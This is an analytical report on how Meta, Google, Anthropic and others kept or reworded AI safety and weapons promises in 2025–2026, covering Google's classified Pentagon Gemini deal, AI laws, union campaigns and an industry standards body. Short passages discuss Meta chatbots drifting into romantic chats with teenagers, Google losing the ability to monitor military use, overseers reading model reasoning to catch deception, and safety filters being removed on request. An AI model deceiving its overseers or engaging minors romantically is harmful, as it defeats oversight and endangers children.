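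Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said the passages were mistaken and contradicted its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. It also admitted enforcing its rules unevenly. The explanation is hard to accept in full, because several departments had read and approved the text.

Within a day, Senator Josh Hawley announced an investigation. Later that month 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for harm to children. Meta then made a series of changes:

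1. At the end of August it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or potentially inappropriate romance with teenagers. It also limited which of its AI characters teenagers could use.
2. In October it announced controls that would let parents switch off their children's private chats with AI characters.
3. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters altogether until a new version was ready. They could still use Meta's general assistant.

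The last step went furthest and is the easiest for an outsider to check, by seeing whether a teenager's account offers the characters. The training is harder to verify because a chatbot might refuse a blunt romantic request but still drift into a romantic conversation over an hour. Someone would have to test it with long chats and repeat the tests whenever Meta changed the model.

Courts have been slower. In March 2026 an American jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a child from addictive social media and ordered them to pay $3 million, with punitive damages still to come. The case was not about the chatbot rules.

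The case also shows a limit of the compliance studies. Wang and colleagues published their scores in August 2025, the month of the Reuters report, and gave Meta the point for protecting children. They followed their method correctly, but it relied only on what companies had chosen to publish, and Meta had not published these rules.

People inside Meta could have told outsiders sooner, but had reason to be nervous. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Meta's written whistleblower policy was reasonable, but that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise the company.

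### New promises, changed practice, new wording and silence

Companies have answered criticism of their safety record in four main ways, and often in several at once.

| Response | Google | Meta | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| New promise | Signed the Seoul commitments after the White House ones | Signed at Seoul; announced parental controls | Microsoft and Amazon also signed at Seoul |
| Changed practice | Fuller and earlier reports on later Gemini models | Removed the passages and restricted teenagers' use of AI characters | Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks by the Seoul deadline |
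| Reworded promise | Less direct language about pausing development | Softer wording on stopping development at critical risk | Anthropic and OpenAI also weakened their promises to pause |
| Silence | No clear answer for months on government testing of Gemini 2.5 Pro | None in these two disputes | Microsoft and Baidu declined to take part in the transparency index |

The easiest response for a company is to make a new promise, particularly one that depends on somebody else. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, said he would support a pause. But all of them wanted competitors in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under rules that everyone could verify, according to the Future of Life Institute. That condition is defensible, since a company that stops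 alone may lose its place to a less careful one, but it also means that none of them has to do anything yet.

A change in practice is worth more than a promise, but a company can reverse it without telling anyone. Google and Meta both changed course after outsiders pointed to something specific, which was a missing report at Google and a few sentences in a rulebook at Meta. General complaints that a company puts speed before safety are much easier to answer with another statement of principles. Meta moved much faster than Google. It faced prosecutors and angry parents, whereas the 60 lawmakers had no power to penalise Google for breaking a voluntary commitment.

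A company that stays silent at least leaves its original promise in place, so critics can keep asking about it. Google refused to answer in April 2025, and in August that refusal became the strongest part of the case against the company.

Rewording a promise is the hardest response to detect. Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a framework. Early versions contained thresholds that nobody knew how to test, and both Google and Meta made some of their rules stricter in the same revisions. But if a company softens a promise before it falls due, an auditor who compares its conduct only with its current framework would find nothing wrong, so any fair check has to include the old versions. At Seoul the companies promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, but Google's current framework lets it keep training a model that has crossed a threshold,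 as long as it considers the weights secure.

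## What became of Google's promise not to build weapons?

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and withdrew the promise in February 2025. Fourteen months later it agreed to let the American military use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

### Project Maven and the 2018 principles

Google supplied some of the technology for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from surveillance drones, partly to help choose targets. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition against the work, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract* (2026) puts the income Google gave up at a few million dollars, which hardly mattered to a company that made most of its money from advertising.

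Google then published its AI Principles, which listed "Applications we will not pursue". These included weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would still work with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. Later that year it dropped its bid for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles, though it also lacked some of the government certifications it needed.

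The wording suited programs built for one job. A missile guidance system plainly has injury as its principal purpose, but Gemini can both summarise a report on spare parts and rank targets. Google could have argued that the list never covered a general model, and its critics could have answered that a targeting system built on Gemini is an "implementation" whose purpose is injury. Nobody outside Google had the right to settle the question, and Google could delete the list at any time.

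In 2018 DeepMind, its three founders and Google's Jeff Dean also signed a public pledge that Google could not edit. They promised to "neither participate in nor support" the development, sale or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

### Why Google removed the list

On 4 February 2025 Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, announced new principles without the list. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security.

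An interviewer later asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the condition he obtained in 2014, that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. He said he had not, and argued that the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win. He added that "nothing's changed about our principles", because Google had always weighed benefits against harms and still had to respect international law and human rights.

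The 2018 principles did weigh benefits against harms, as Hassabis said, but for other risky technologies. They excluded weapons and some kinds of surveillance outright. Turner objects in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later. The change also made it harder for staff to object, because they now had to persuade managers that a project's harms outweighed its benefits instead of pointing to a sentence that forbade it.

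### The 2026 agreement

On 27 April 2026 Google amended an existing contract with the Pentagon to extend Gemini to classified networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* reported that the original contract was worth $200 million and covered unclassified systems. Military staff use the classified networks to plan missions and choose weapons targets, among other things.

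The contract is secret. Most of what the public knows about it comes from an anonymous source who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, as Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* explains.

| Reported term | How the public knows | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon may use Gemini for "any lawful government purpose" | Press reports; a Pentagon official later spoke publicly of "all lawful use cases" | Google has agreed to every lawful use in advance |
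| Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight | Press reports only | States an intention, with no enforceable duty |
| Google has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions | Press reports only | Google cannot block a particular lawful use |
| Google must help adjust safety settings and filters when the government asks | Press reports only | Google may have to remove a safeguard that gets in the way |

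The sentence on weapons and surveillance is weak. "Should not" normally expresses a wish, and a lawyer who wanted to bind the Pentagon would write "shall not". The sentence also allows autonomous weapons that have "appropriate human oversight and control", without defining "appropriate". Depending on how the sentence is read, it may allow mass surveillance on the same condition.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, said that OpenAI's contract seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance and that Google's did not (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). OpenAI also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). These comparisons are provisional because OpenAI has published only part of its contract,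 and other clauses may weaken the guarantee.

The word "lawful" gives less protection than it seems to. American agencies may buy personal data from commercial brokers, and legal experts told Nolan that feeding such data to an AI system could amount to mass surveillance without breaking current law. If an agency bought location records for a million phones, analysts could examine only a few of the owners, but a general model could profile each one. Congress has not set limits on this or on most other military uses of AI.

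Google would also struggle to detect misuse. The classified networks are not connected to its own systems, so it cannot see what officers ask Gemini or what they do with the answers. It therefore loses the monitoring that its frontier safety framework partly relies on. Turner adds that human overseers need to read a model's written reasoning to catch deception, and doubts that the military has people trained to do so. The military could train them, and may already be doing so in secret.

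### What the staff and management said

By the time Google signed, more than 600 employees had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. Reported totals differ, almost certainly because people kept adding their names. The Next Web counted over 580, including 20 directors and vice presidents, and *Google's Gemini AI Cleared for Classified Pentagon Operations* reported more than 600. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had about a thousand signatures a week later. Over 100 DeepMind employees signed a separate letter opposing the use of their work for weapons.

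Even a thousand was only a quarter of the number who had protested against Maven. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs had made people more cautious. Google never announced the agreement to its staff, so some did not know about it.

Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, defended military work in general but did not directly confirm the contract. In a memo quoted in Value the Markets' *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*, he wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days". Google also said it supported a consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight. It described providing access to its commercial models on standard industry terms as a responsible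 way to support national security.

Google still refuses some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. It officially blamed a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. So Google's reviewers can stop a project when they know what it is for, but under the classified agreement they usually will not know.

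### Alex Turner's attempt to stop the agreement

Turner, then a research scientist at DeepMind, spent about two months trying to stop the deal. He thought Google could easily replace a hundred unhappy engineers but would struggle to replace a few famous ones, so he focused on Dean, who was then Google's chief scientist and helped lead Gemini.

In late February, Turner collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed the two red lines, surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March, Dean signed a court brief by AI professionals supporting Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon over the same issue. The New York Times then reported that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google, partly because employees had signed the brief and partly because of Maven.

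Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for terms that Google could offer. Gemini would not help select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, or turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. The military could still use it for missile defence, logistics and most intelligence analysis. Seven senior employees would review contracts and advise the chief scientist. Management could overrule them, but would have to disclose that it had done so in a yearly report to AI staff.

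Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review group. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They referred him to their employees, who liked it but said an answer would take months. Google signed before anyone had evaluated the proposal.

Turner had also asked for help outside Google, from Stuart Russell, a leading campaigner against autonomous weapons. Russell called the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an "extortion racket" at a conference. He said his organisation, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, would probably poll its members on a statement, but it never did.

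Senior managers had repeatedly assured Turner that Google would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. He predicted in a memo that it would, and resigned after it did. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, also left because of the agreement.

Turner's account is detailed, but he admits that readers cannot check what he says about private conversations. His judgement of Dean is the least certain part. He infers from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign, but Dean may have pressed Pichai hard and lost. There is no public evidence that the contract was a reason for Dean's departure that August.

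### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic objected to less military work than its reputation suggests. Its terms for the Pentagon already allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms excluded two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

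In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace these limits with permission for "all lawful uses". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, answered that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he might declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger national security. He also threatened to use an emergency law to force it to supply Claude without limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since Hegseth was treating Claude as both dangerous and indispensable.

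Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement the same day and said it protected the same two red lines. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia also accepted terms similar to Google's, Nolan reported. Microsoft nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, which Google declined to do.

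Anthropic's limits on the military's use of Claude were only contractual. The company could not enforce them through software or see how the military used Claude. Turner notes that Amodei still did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. Anthropic was therefore defending a binding clause that would have given it grounds to act if a breach was discovered and given officers a reason to avoid one.

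The government applied the label under two laws, and the dispute has since produced conflicting results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the label under one of them. Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its own model. The Pentagon remained free to buy from another company.

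On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under a broader 2018 law. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic's training choices shape each new version of Claude, so the company could limit what the military's future software would do. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and warned that the majority's reading would also force the next supplier to accept the government's terms or risk the label.

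On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Going into December, Anthropic had defeated only one of the two labels. A defence bill before Congress in July would stop the government from using such labels against American companies that decline contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

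### Should the promise have held?

The argument for supplying the military is that other countries will use AI in war whatever Google does, and democracies whose armed forces have worse systems than their enemies may fail to deter wars or may lose them. On this view, a company protected by those forces has some duty to help, and if careful developers refuse, the military will buy from careless ones.

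Another argument is that the government should decide how the military uses AI, because voters can remove a government but have no say over Anthropic's or Google's management. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds that commanders face uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. An officer planning an operation needs to know that the software will remain available.

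Defenders of the promise can accept most of this. Google could have sold Gemini for logistics, cyber defence and intelligence analysis while ruling out two uses, much as Anthropic did. A company that turns down some military work is not commanding the army, which can buy from someone else. This argument is weaker when only a handful of companies make frontier models, because if they all insisted on the same limits, they would in effect be making military policy.

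But the elected Congress has not made that policy either. Until it does, an "all lawful use" contract leaves the executive branch to decide how the military uses a new technology, and the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful. Current models may also be unfit for the work. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are still too slow and too large to run inside a drone, and worried more about later systems that the military might buy on the same terms.

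A promise not to build weapons is supposed to hold even when keeping it is inconvenient. Researchers joined DeepMind, and some turned down other jobs, partly because of what its leaders had said about weapons. If Google can drop that promise when the world becomes more dangerous, people have less reason to believe its promises about dangerous models, which it will also have to keep under pressure.

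The case for arming democracies well is strong, but it supports selling Gemini to the Pentagon much more than it supports doing so without binding limits. Google's best defence is that the Pentagon would not accept such limits, so Google had to choose between these terms and no contract. It could have chosen no contract, as it did in 2018.

### Did ownership make the difference?

Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all own in-house labs, accepted the Pentagon's terms. So did xAI, which had by then become part of SpaceX. Of the independent labs, OpenAI accepted and Anthropic refused. These are only a few cases, but they show that independence did not guarantee a refusal.

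Ownership is also a poor explanation. In 2018 Google already owned DeepMind and was controlled by the same two founders, yet it gave up Maven. By 2026 it had much more to lose by refusing. The Next Web puts the market for classified AI at tens of billions of dollars, competitors had already signed, and the government had just shown what it would do to a company that refused.

A large parent company may have more to fear from such a government. Google had many other public contracts and was fighting antitrust cases, and Turner warned colleagues that these would make it give in. Hegseth's first order told defence contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. A similar order against Google could have affected its cloud, advertising and office software businesses. But Google could survive the loss of its military sales, and the Pentagon would have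 found it harder to do without Google than without a single AI developer.

Ownership had a clearer effect on who could refuse. Amodei ran Anthropic and could turn the Pentagon down, while at Google the decision belonged to Pichai, whatever DeepMind's researchers wanted. Still, an independent DeepMind might well have signed too, because its leader, Hassabis, had helped announce the removal of the weapons list and defended it afterwards.

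## Who outside management can enforce a promise?

Google could drop its promise on weapons because nobody outside the company had a legal right to enforce it. Laws in California and the European Union now give its promises about severe risks more protection by requiring large AI developers to keep parts of them. Employees, protesters and rival companies can put pressure on a parent company, but they cannot order it to hold back a model. Shareholders cannot order this either, and they have the least power at Google and Meta, where the founders can outvote them.

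### What the laws require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The state then amended it to resemble California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine their developers until 2 August 2026.

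| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Strictest duties normally start above 10²⁵ calculations |
| Developers with the main duties | Yearly revenue above $500 million, including affiliates | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Any company that offers such a model in the EU |
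| Main documents | Public safety framework and a report with each new model | Much the same as in California | Technical and safety documents, mostly for regulators |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
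| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |

An in-house lab easily passes the revenue test because its parent's income counts. Its models are less certain to pass the computing test. A common estimate of the calculations needed for pretraining is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights in use at a time and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 uses 80 billion weights at a time. If Microsoft trained it on 30 trillion tokens, a plausible but invented figure, the total would be 6 × 80 billion × 30 trillion, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵. That is above the European threshold but only about a seventh of the American one. Later training also counts and may add a lot, but a company that trains efficiently could still build a strong model that the two state laws do not cover.

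SB 53's most important rule requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If Google's framework requires a safety case before a release and Google skips it, California's attorney general can take Google to court. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

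The report on a new model must appear no later than the model itself. A model card as late as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law. Google published its detailed safety report on Gemini 4 Argon after the model's limited launch. Whether that would break the law depends on whether the launch counted as deployment and on what else Google had published by then.

SB 53 largely lets the company decide what its framework says, and the company can weaken a rule if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it riskier to break a promise secretly but does little to stop a company from rewriting one openly. It also would not have stopped Google from dropping its weapons promise, which was never part of its safety framework.

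The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have judged the danger for itself. The amended law dropped that ban and cut the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million.

### What Europe adds

The EU's law gives regulators more power over a company's decisions about its models. The AI Office can demand documents, test a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a danger, so an investigation can start without a report from the company.

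A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet the AI Act's duties. Under its safety chapter, a company sends the AI Office its framework and a safety report on each model. The company must say who inside it is responsible for managing the risks and, with some exceptions, bring in independent testers. So the AI Office can learn who makes up the unnamed "governance function" in Google's published framework, even if the public can't.

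Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and none of the large Chinese platforms was among the first signatories. Meta must still comply with the law, but it has to show in some other way that it does, and it can expect more questions from the AI Office. California law separately requires Meta to follow its own framework.

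Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was about $400 billion, so a fine of 3% would be about $12 billion. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million. Google's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 averaged more than that every three minutes. A California case could still hurt Google through bad publicity and any internal documents it had to hand over.

Apparently, neither law had led to a fine against Google, Meta, Microsoft or Amazon by early December 2026. The first prominent accusation under SB 53 was against an independent lab, OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act independently for long periods, and that this one could not. The two sides disagreed about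 the meaning of an ambiguous sentence that OpenAI had written itself. Outsiders could only complain to the attorney general, because SB 53 gives the public no right to sue over such a breach.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes Congress or a court, and in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. SB 53 still appeared to be in force at the start of December 2026.

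Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, has no similar law. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the companies' consent, so the lawmakers who objected to the late Gemini report could do little more than write a letter.

### The union campaign at DeepMind

In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind in London voted 98% in favour of seeking union recognition. On 5 May, the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as staff representatives, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The request covered about 1,000 people, and recognition would make DeepMind the first frontier AI lab with a recognised union.

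The employees wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its promise on weapons and surveillance. They also asked for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that staff might regain some influence through a seat in the ethics or release reviews, or even on Alphabet's board. DeepMind's founders, who ranked far above the union's members, had once sought similar powers for independent directors.

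Google replied that "there has been no vote to unionize". This was correct in that only union members had voted, so the 98% is weak evidence of what everyone else in the London office thought. On 19 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, the state-funded conciliation service, as CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) confirmed. The offer opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend, according to Muvija M's *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks did not settle the matter. By 1 December staff were expecting a ballot covering about 1,200 people, Steinhorn reported.

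If an employer refuses recognition, a union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal. According to the government's guide, *Statutory Recognition*, at least 10% of the workers concerned must already be members. The committee can recognise the union without a ballot if more than half are members. Otherwise it can hold a ballot, in which the union needs a majority of the votes.

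This became easier in April 2026. Unions no longer have to show in advance that most of the staff probably support them, and yes votes no longer have to make up at least 40% of the whole group, as *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) explains. In a group of 1,200, the old rule required at least 480 yes votes. Now, if only 500 people vote, 251 are enough. A narrow win on a low turnout would still leave the union weak in negotiations, and its supporters told Steinhorn they hoped more than half the office would vote. If the union loses, it must wait three years before applying again for the same group.

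### What recognition would compel

Google would have to bargain over much less than the employees have asked for. The *Employment Relations Act 1999* defines collective bargaining in these cases as negotiations on "pay, hours and holidays", unless both sides agree to add other subjects. Google has made this argument to the staff, and it seems to be right on the law. The union could ask for an ethics body or a right to refuse work, but Google could decline to discuss either.

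Even on pay, Google would only have to negotiate. If Google and the union cannot agree on how to negotiate, the tribunal can impose a procedure that has the force of a contract. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Method Decision*, a court can then order a party to follow it. The court could make Google attend a meeting about salaries but could not make it accept the union's figure.

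The employees' leverage still comes mainly from how hard they are to replace, and the CWU's campaign plans include "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as the Gemini assistant. A union can organise a strike without recognition from the employer, but British law mostly protects strikes over workplace matters such as pay and duties. A strike over the right to refuse certain tasks would probably qualify more easily than one demanding that Google cancel its Pentagon agreement. Employees who protest in a less organised way risk being fired. In 2024, according to The Next Web, Google fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud services to the Israeli government.

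*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 Google agreed to let a second union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, where Google has more than 7,000 staff. Meta had signed a similar agreement in September. A new law had just given unions a right of access to workplaces, with fines of up to £500,000 for employers that keep refusing. Prospect also wants recognition at Google and a say over how the company introduces AI at work. Recognising Prospect could conflict with the DeepMind campaign, because the tribunal must reject a new application if another union already has a recognition agreement covering even one worker in the same group. There is no sign that Google intends to use Prospect to block an application.

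### Sofia Liguori and the ban on criticism

The clearest gain for DeepMind's staff so far came from the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on using AI to save energy in electricity networks. Liguori objected to Project Nimbus and then to the Pentagon agreement. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused when Liguori asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting. Liguori formally resigned on 20 October 2026 and spoke publicly, despite a contract that banned criticism of the company for life.

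Other British employees then found the same clause in their own contracts. In early November a Google executive told them that the company would not enforce it against people who had left. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind: contracts ban criticism for life* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reported that Google had also removed the lifelong ban from contracts for new staff. Employees wanted it removed from existing contracts too, and by December Google was considering it.

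That caution is understandable, since Google could go back on an assurance more easily than on a signed contract. The clause affects every other form of enforcement, because regulators and journalists often need an insider to reveal a broken promise. British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, even after they leave, but a researcher who thinks a model was tested too hastily may not know whether that counts. SB 53 gives more specific protection to employees in California who manage severe AI risks, and requires large developers there to provide an anonymous way to report those risks.

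Google changed its position within about two weeks of the resignation. No other employee demand in 2026 succeeded as quickly, perhaps because Google gave up little by agreeing and the clause was embarrassing to defend. The same pressure had not changed the company's position on Nimbus or the Pentagon.

### Protests and the hunger strike

Protesters have no formal power over DeepMind, but they have repeatedly gathered outside its London offices. On 30 June 2025 several dozen supporters of PauseAI held a mock trial there and accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wanted Google to disclose who had tested the model and when, and to publish future safety reports on time. Google named some of the outside testers that August, after the lawmakers' letter and further questions from the press, so the protest may have helped but was not the only pressure.

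The most drastic protest began in early September 2025, when Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet started a hunger strike outside DeepMind's London office. Another activist, Guido Reichstadter, was already on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Trazzi and Sheremet asked Demis Hassabis to promise that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to stop as well. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week for medical reasons, and Sheremet ended his after a little more than two weeks, both without getting the promise.

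The condition made the hunger strikers' request fairly modest, since Google would not have had to stop alone. In January 2026, Hassabis said he would support a pause if everyone else joined it, which is close to what they had asked for. But he had worried about a race between AI developers long before the hunger strike, and there is no evidence that it changed his mind. His answer also did not bind Google, and he stopped running the lab seven months later.

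PauseAI and other groups protested again outside Google's London offices in February 2026, as a photograph in *Google DeepMind staff unionise over Israel and US military ties* shows. Protests can draw reporters to a broken promise, but a company willing to put up with the publicity can wait for the protests to end.

### A regulator run by the industry

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models before release and could slow the whole industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He argued that AI was improving so quickly that testing had to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous".

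His model, FINRA (the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority), is a private organisation funded by its members. The law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, so they cannot escape an awkward rule by resigning their membership. FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were soon discussing their own version, an AI standards body. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported in September that the talks began before Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*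 (2026).

Nine days later, the three companies had dropped government oversight, an important part of Hassabis's proposal, from the plan and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, people familiar with the matter told reporters for The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. At the start of December, the body still seemed to be at the planning stage.

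Google was the only one of the parent companies to take part in these talks. Gold (2026) wrote in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* that Mark Zuckerberg had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. Without a law that requires membership, Meta could stay outside and release models on its own schedule, and Google could leave if a decision went against it. Google's founders and managers would still decide whether to obey. The body could publish a bad test result but, unlike FINRA, could not expel a company from the business.

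The obvious objection is that the firms would be policing themselves. They would pay the body's staff and probably help write its tests, and each would know that a strict ruling against a competitor could later become a precedent against its own model. They might also write rules that suit large companies but are hard for smaller ones to afford. Miranda Bogen, who studies AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, raised another problem, which applies to all outside testing. She told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that testers "can't change companies' behavior" unless other measures support them, such as a duty to fix the problems they find and a way to tell outsiders about failed tests.

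Supporters can reply that each company already judges its own models, so even an imperfect shared body would add a second opinion. It could hire people who understand the newest systems, which governments have found difficult, and revise a test in weeks, while a law might take years. It could also start before Congress agrees on legislation. FINRA shows that a regulator funded by industry can still be useful, but it mainly supports the version Hassabis first proposed, because FINRA's power comes from law.

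In September, Elon Musk suggested that the leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. A competitor would have the skill to find dangers and little reason to hide them. But it would gain from delaying a rival's launch, so somebody independent would have to check its findings.

Congress could make outside evaluation compulsory. Rubio-Licht reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require frontier developers to place outside evaluators inside their development process, and that OpenAI supports it. These evaluators could see a model months before its release, when the company can still change it easily. But Google would still make the final decision on a Gemini model unless the law also let someone act on a failed test.

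## Is a lab safer inside a large company than on its own?

Outsiders can seldom stop a model before its release, so it matters a lot what kind of company makes the decision. Some people have more trust in a large company with money and experience, and others in a lab whose legal purpose includes safety. Both views rest on claims about how companies behave, and the past few years provide evidence about most of those claims.

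### The case for a large parent company

The argument for in-house labs has three premises:

1. A lab whose parent earns its money elsewhere is under less pressure to release a model early.
2. Large technology companies are better at protecting model weights from thieves.
3. Large companies have more to lose from a scandal, so they take fewer risks.

If all three are true, Google should find it easier than OpenAI or Anthropic to hold back a dangerous model.

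Google can afford to wait, since advertising revenue supported it while Gemini 3.5 Pro repeatedly missed its release dates. But the people who run a lab can lose their positions even when the company is in no danger. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that when something at Google badly underperforms, the company usually responds with "a huge reorg" and reallocates computing power. Google reorganised the lab that August, although a spokesperson said the lab would keep its research autonomy. A manager who expects such a response has a reason to release a model soon.

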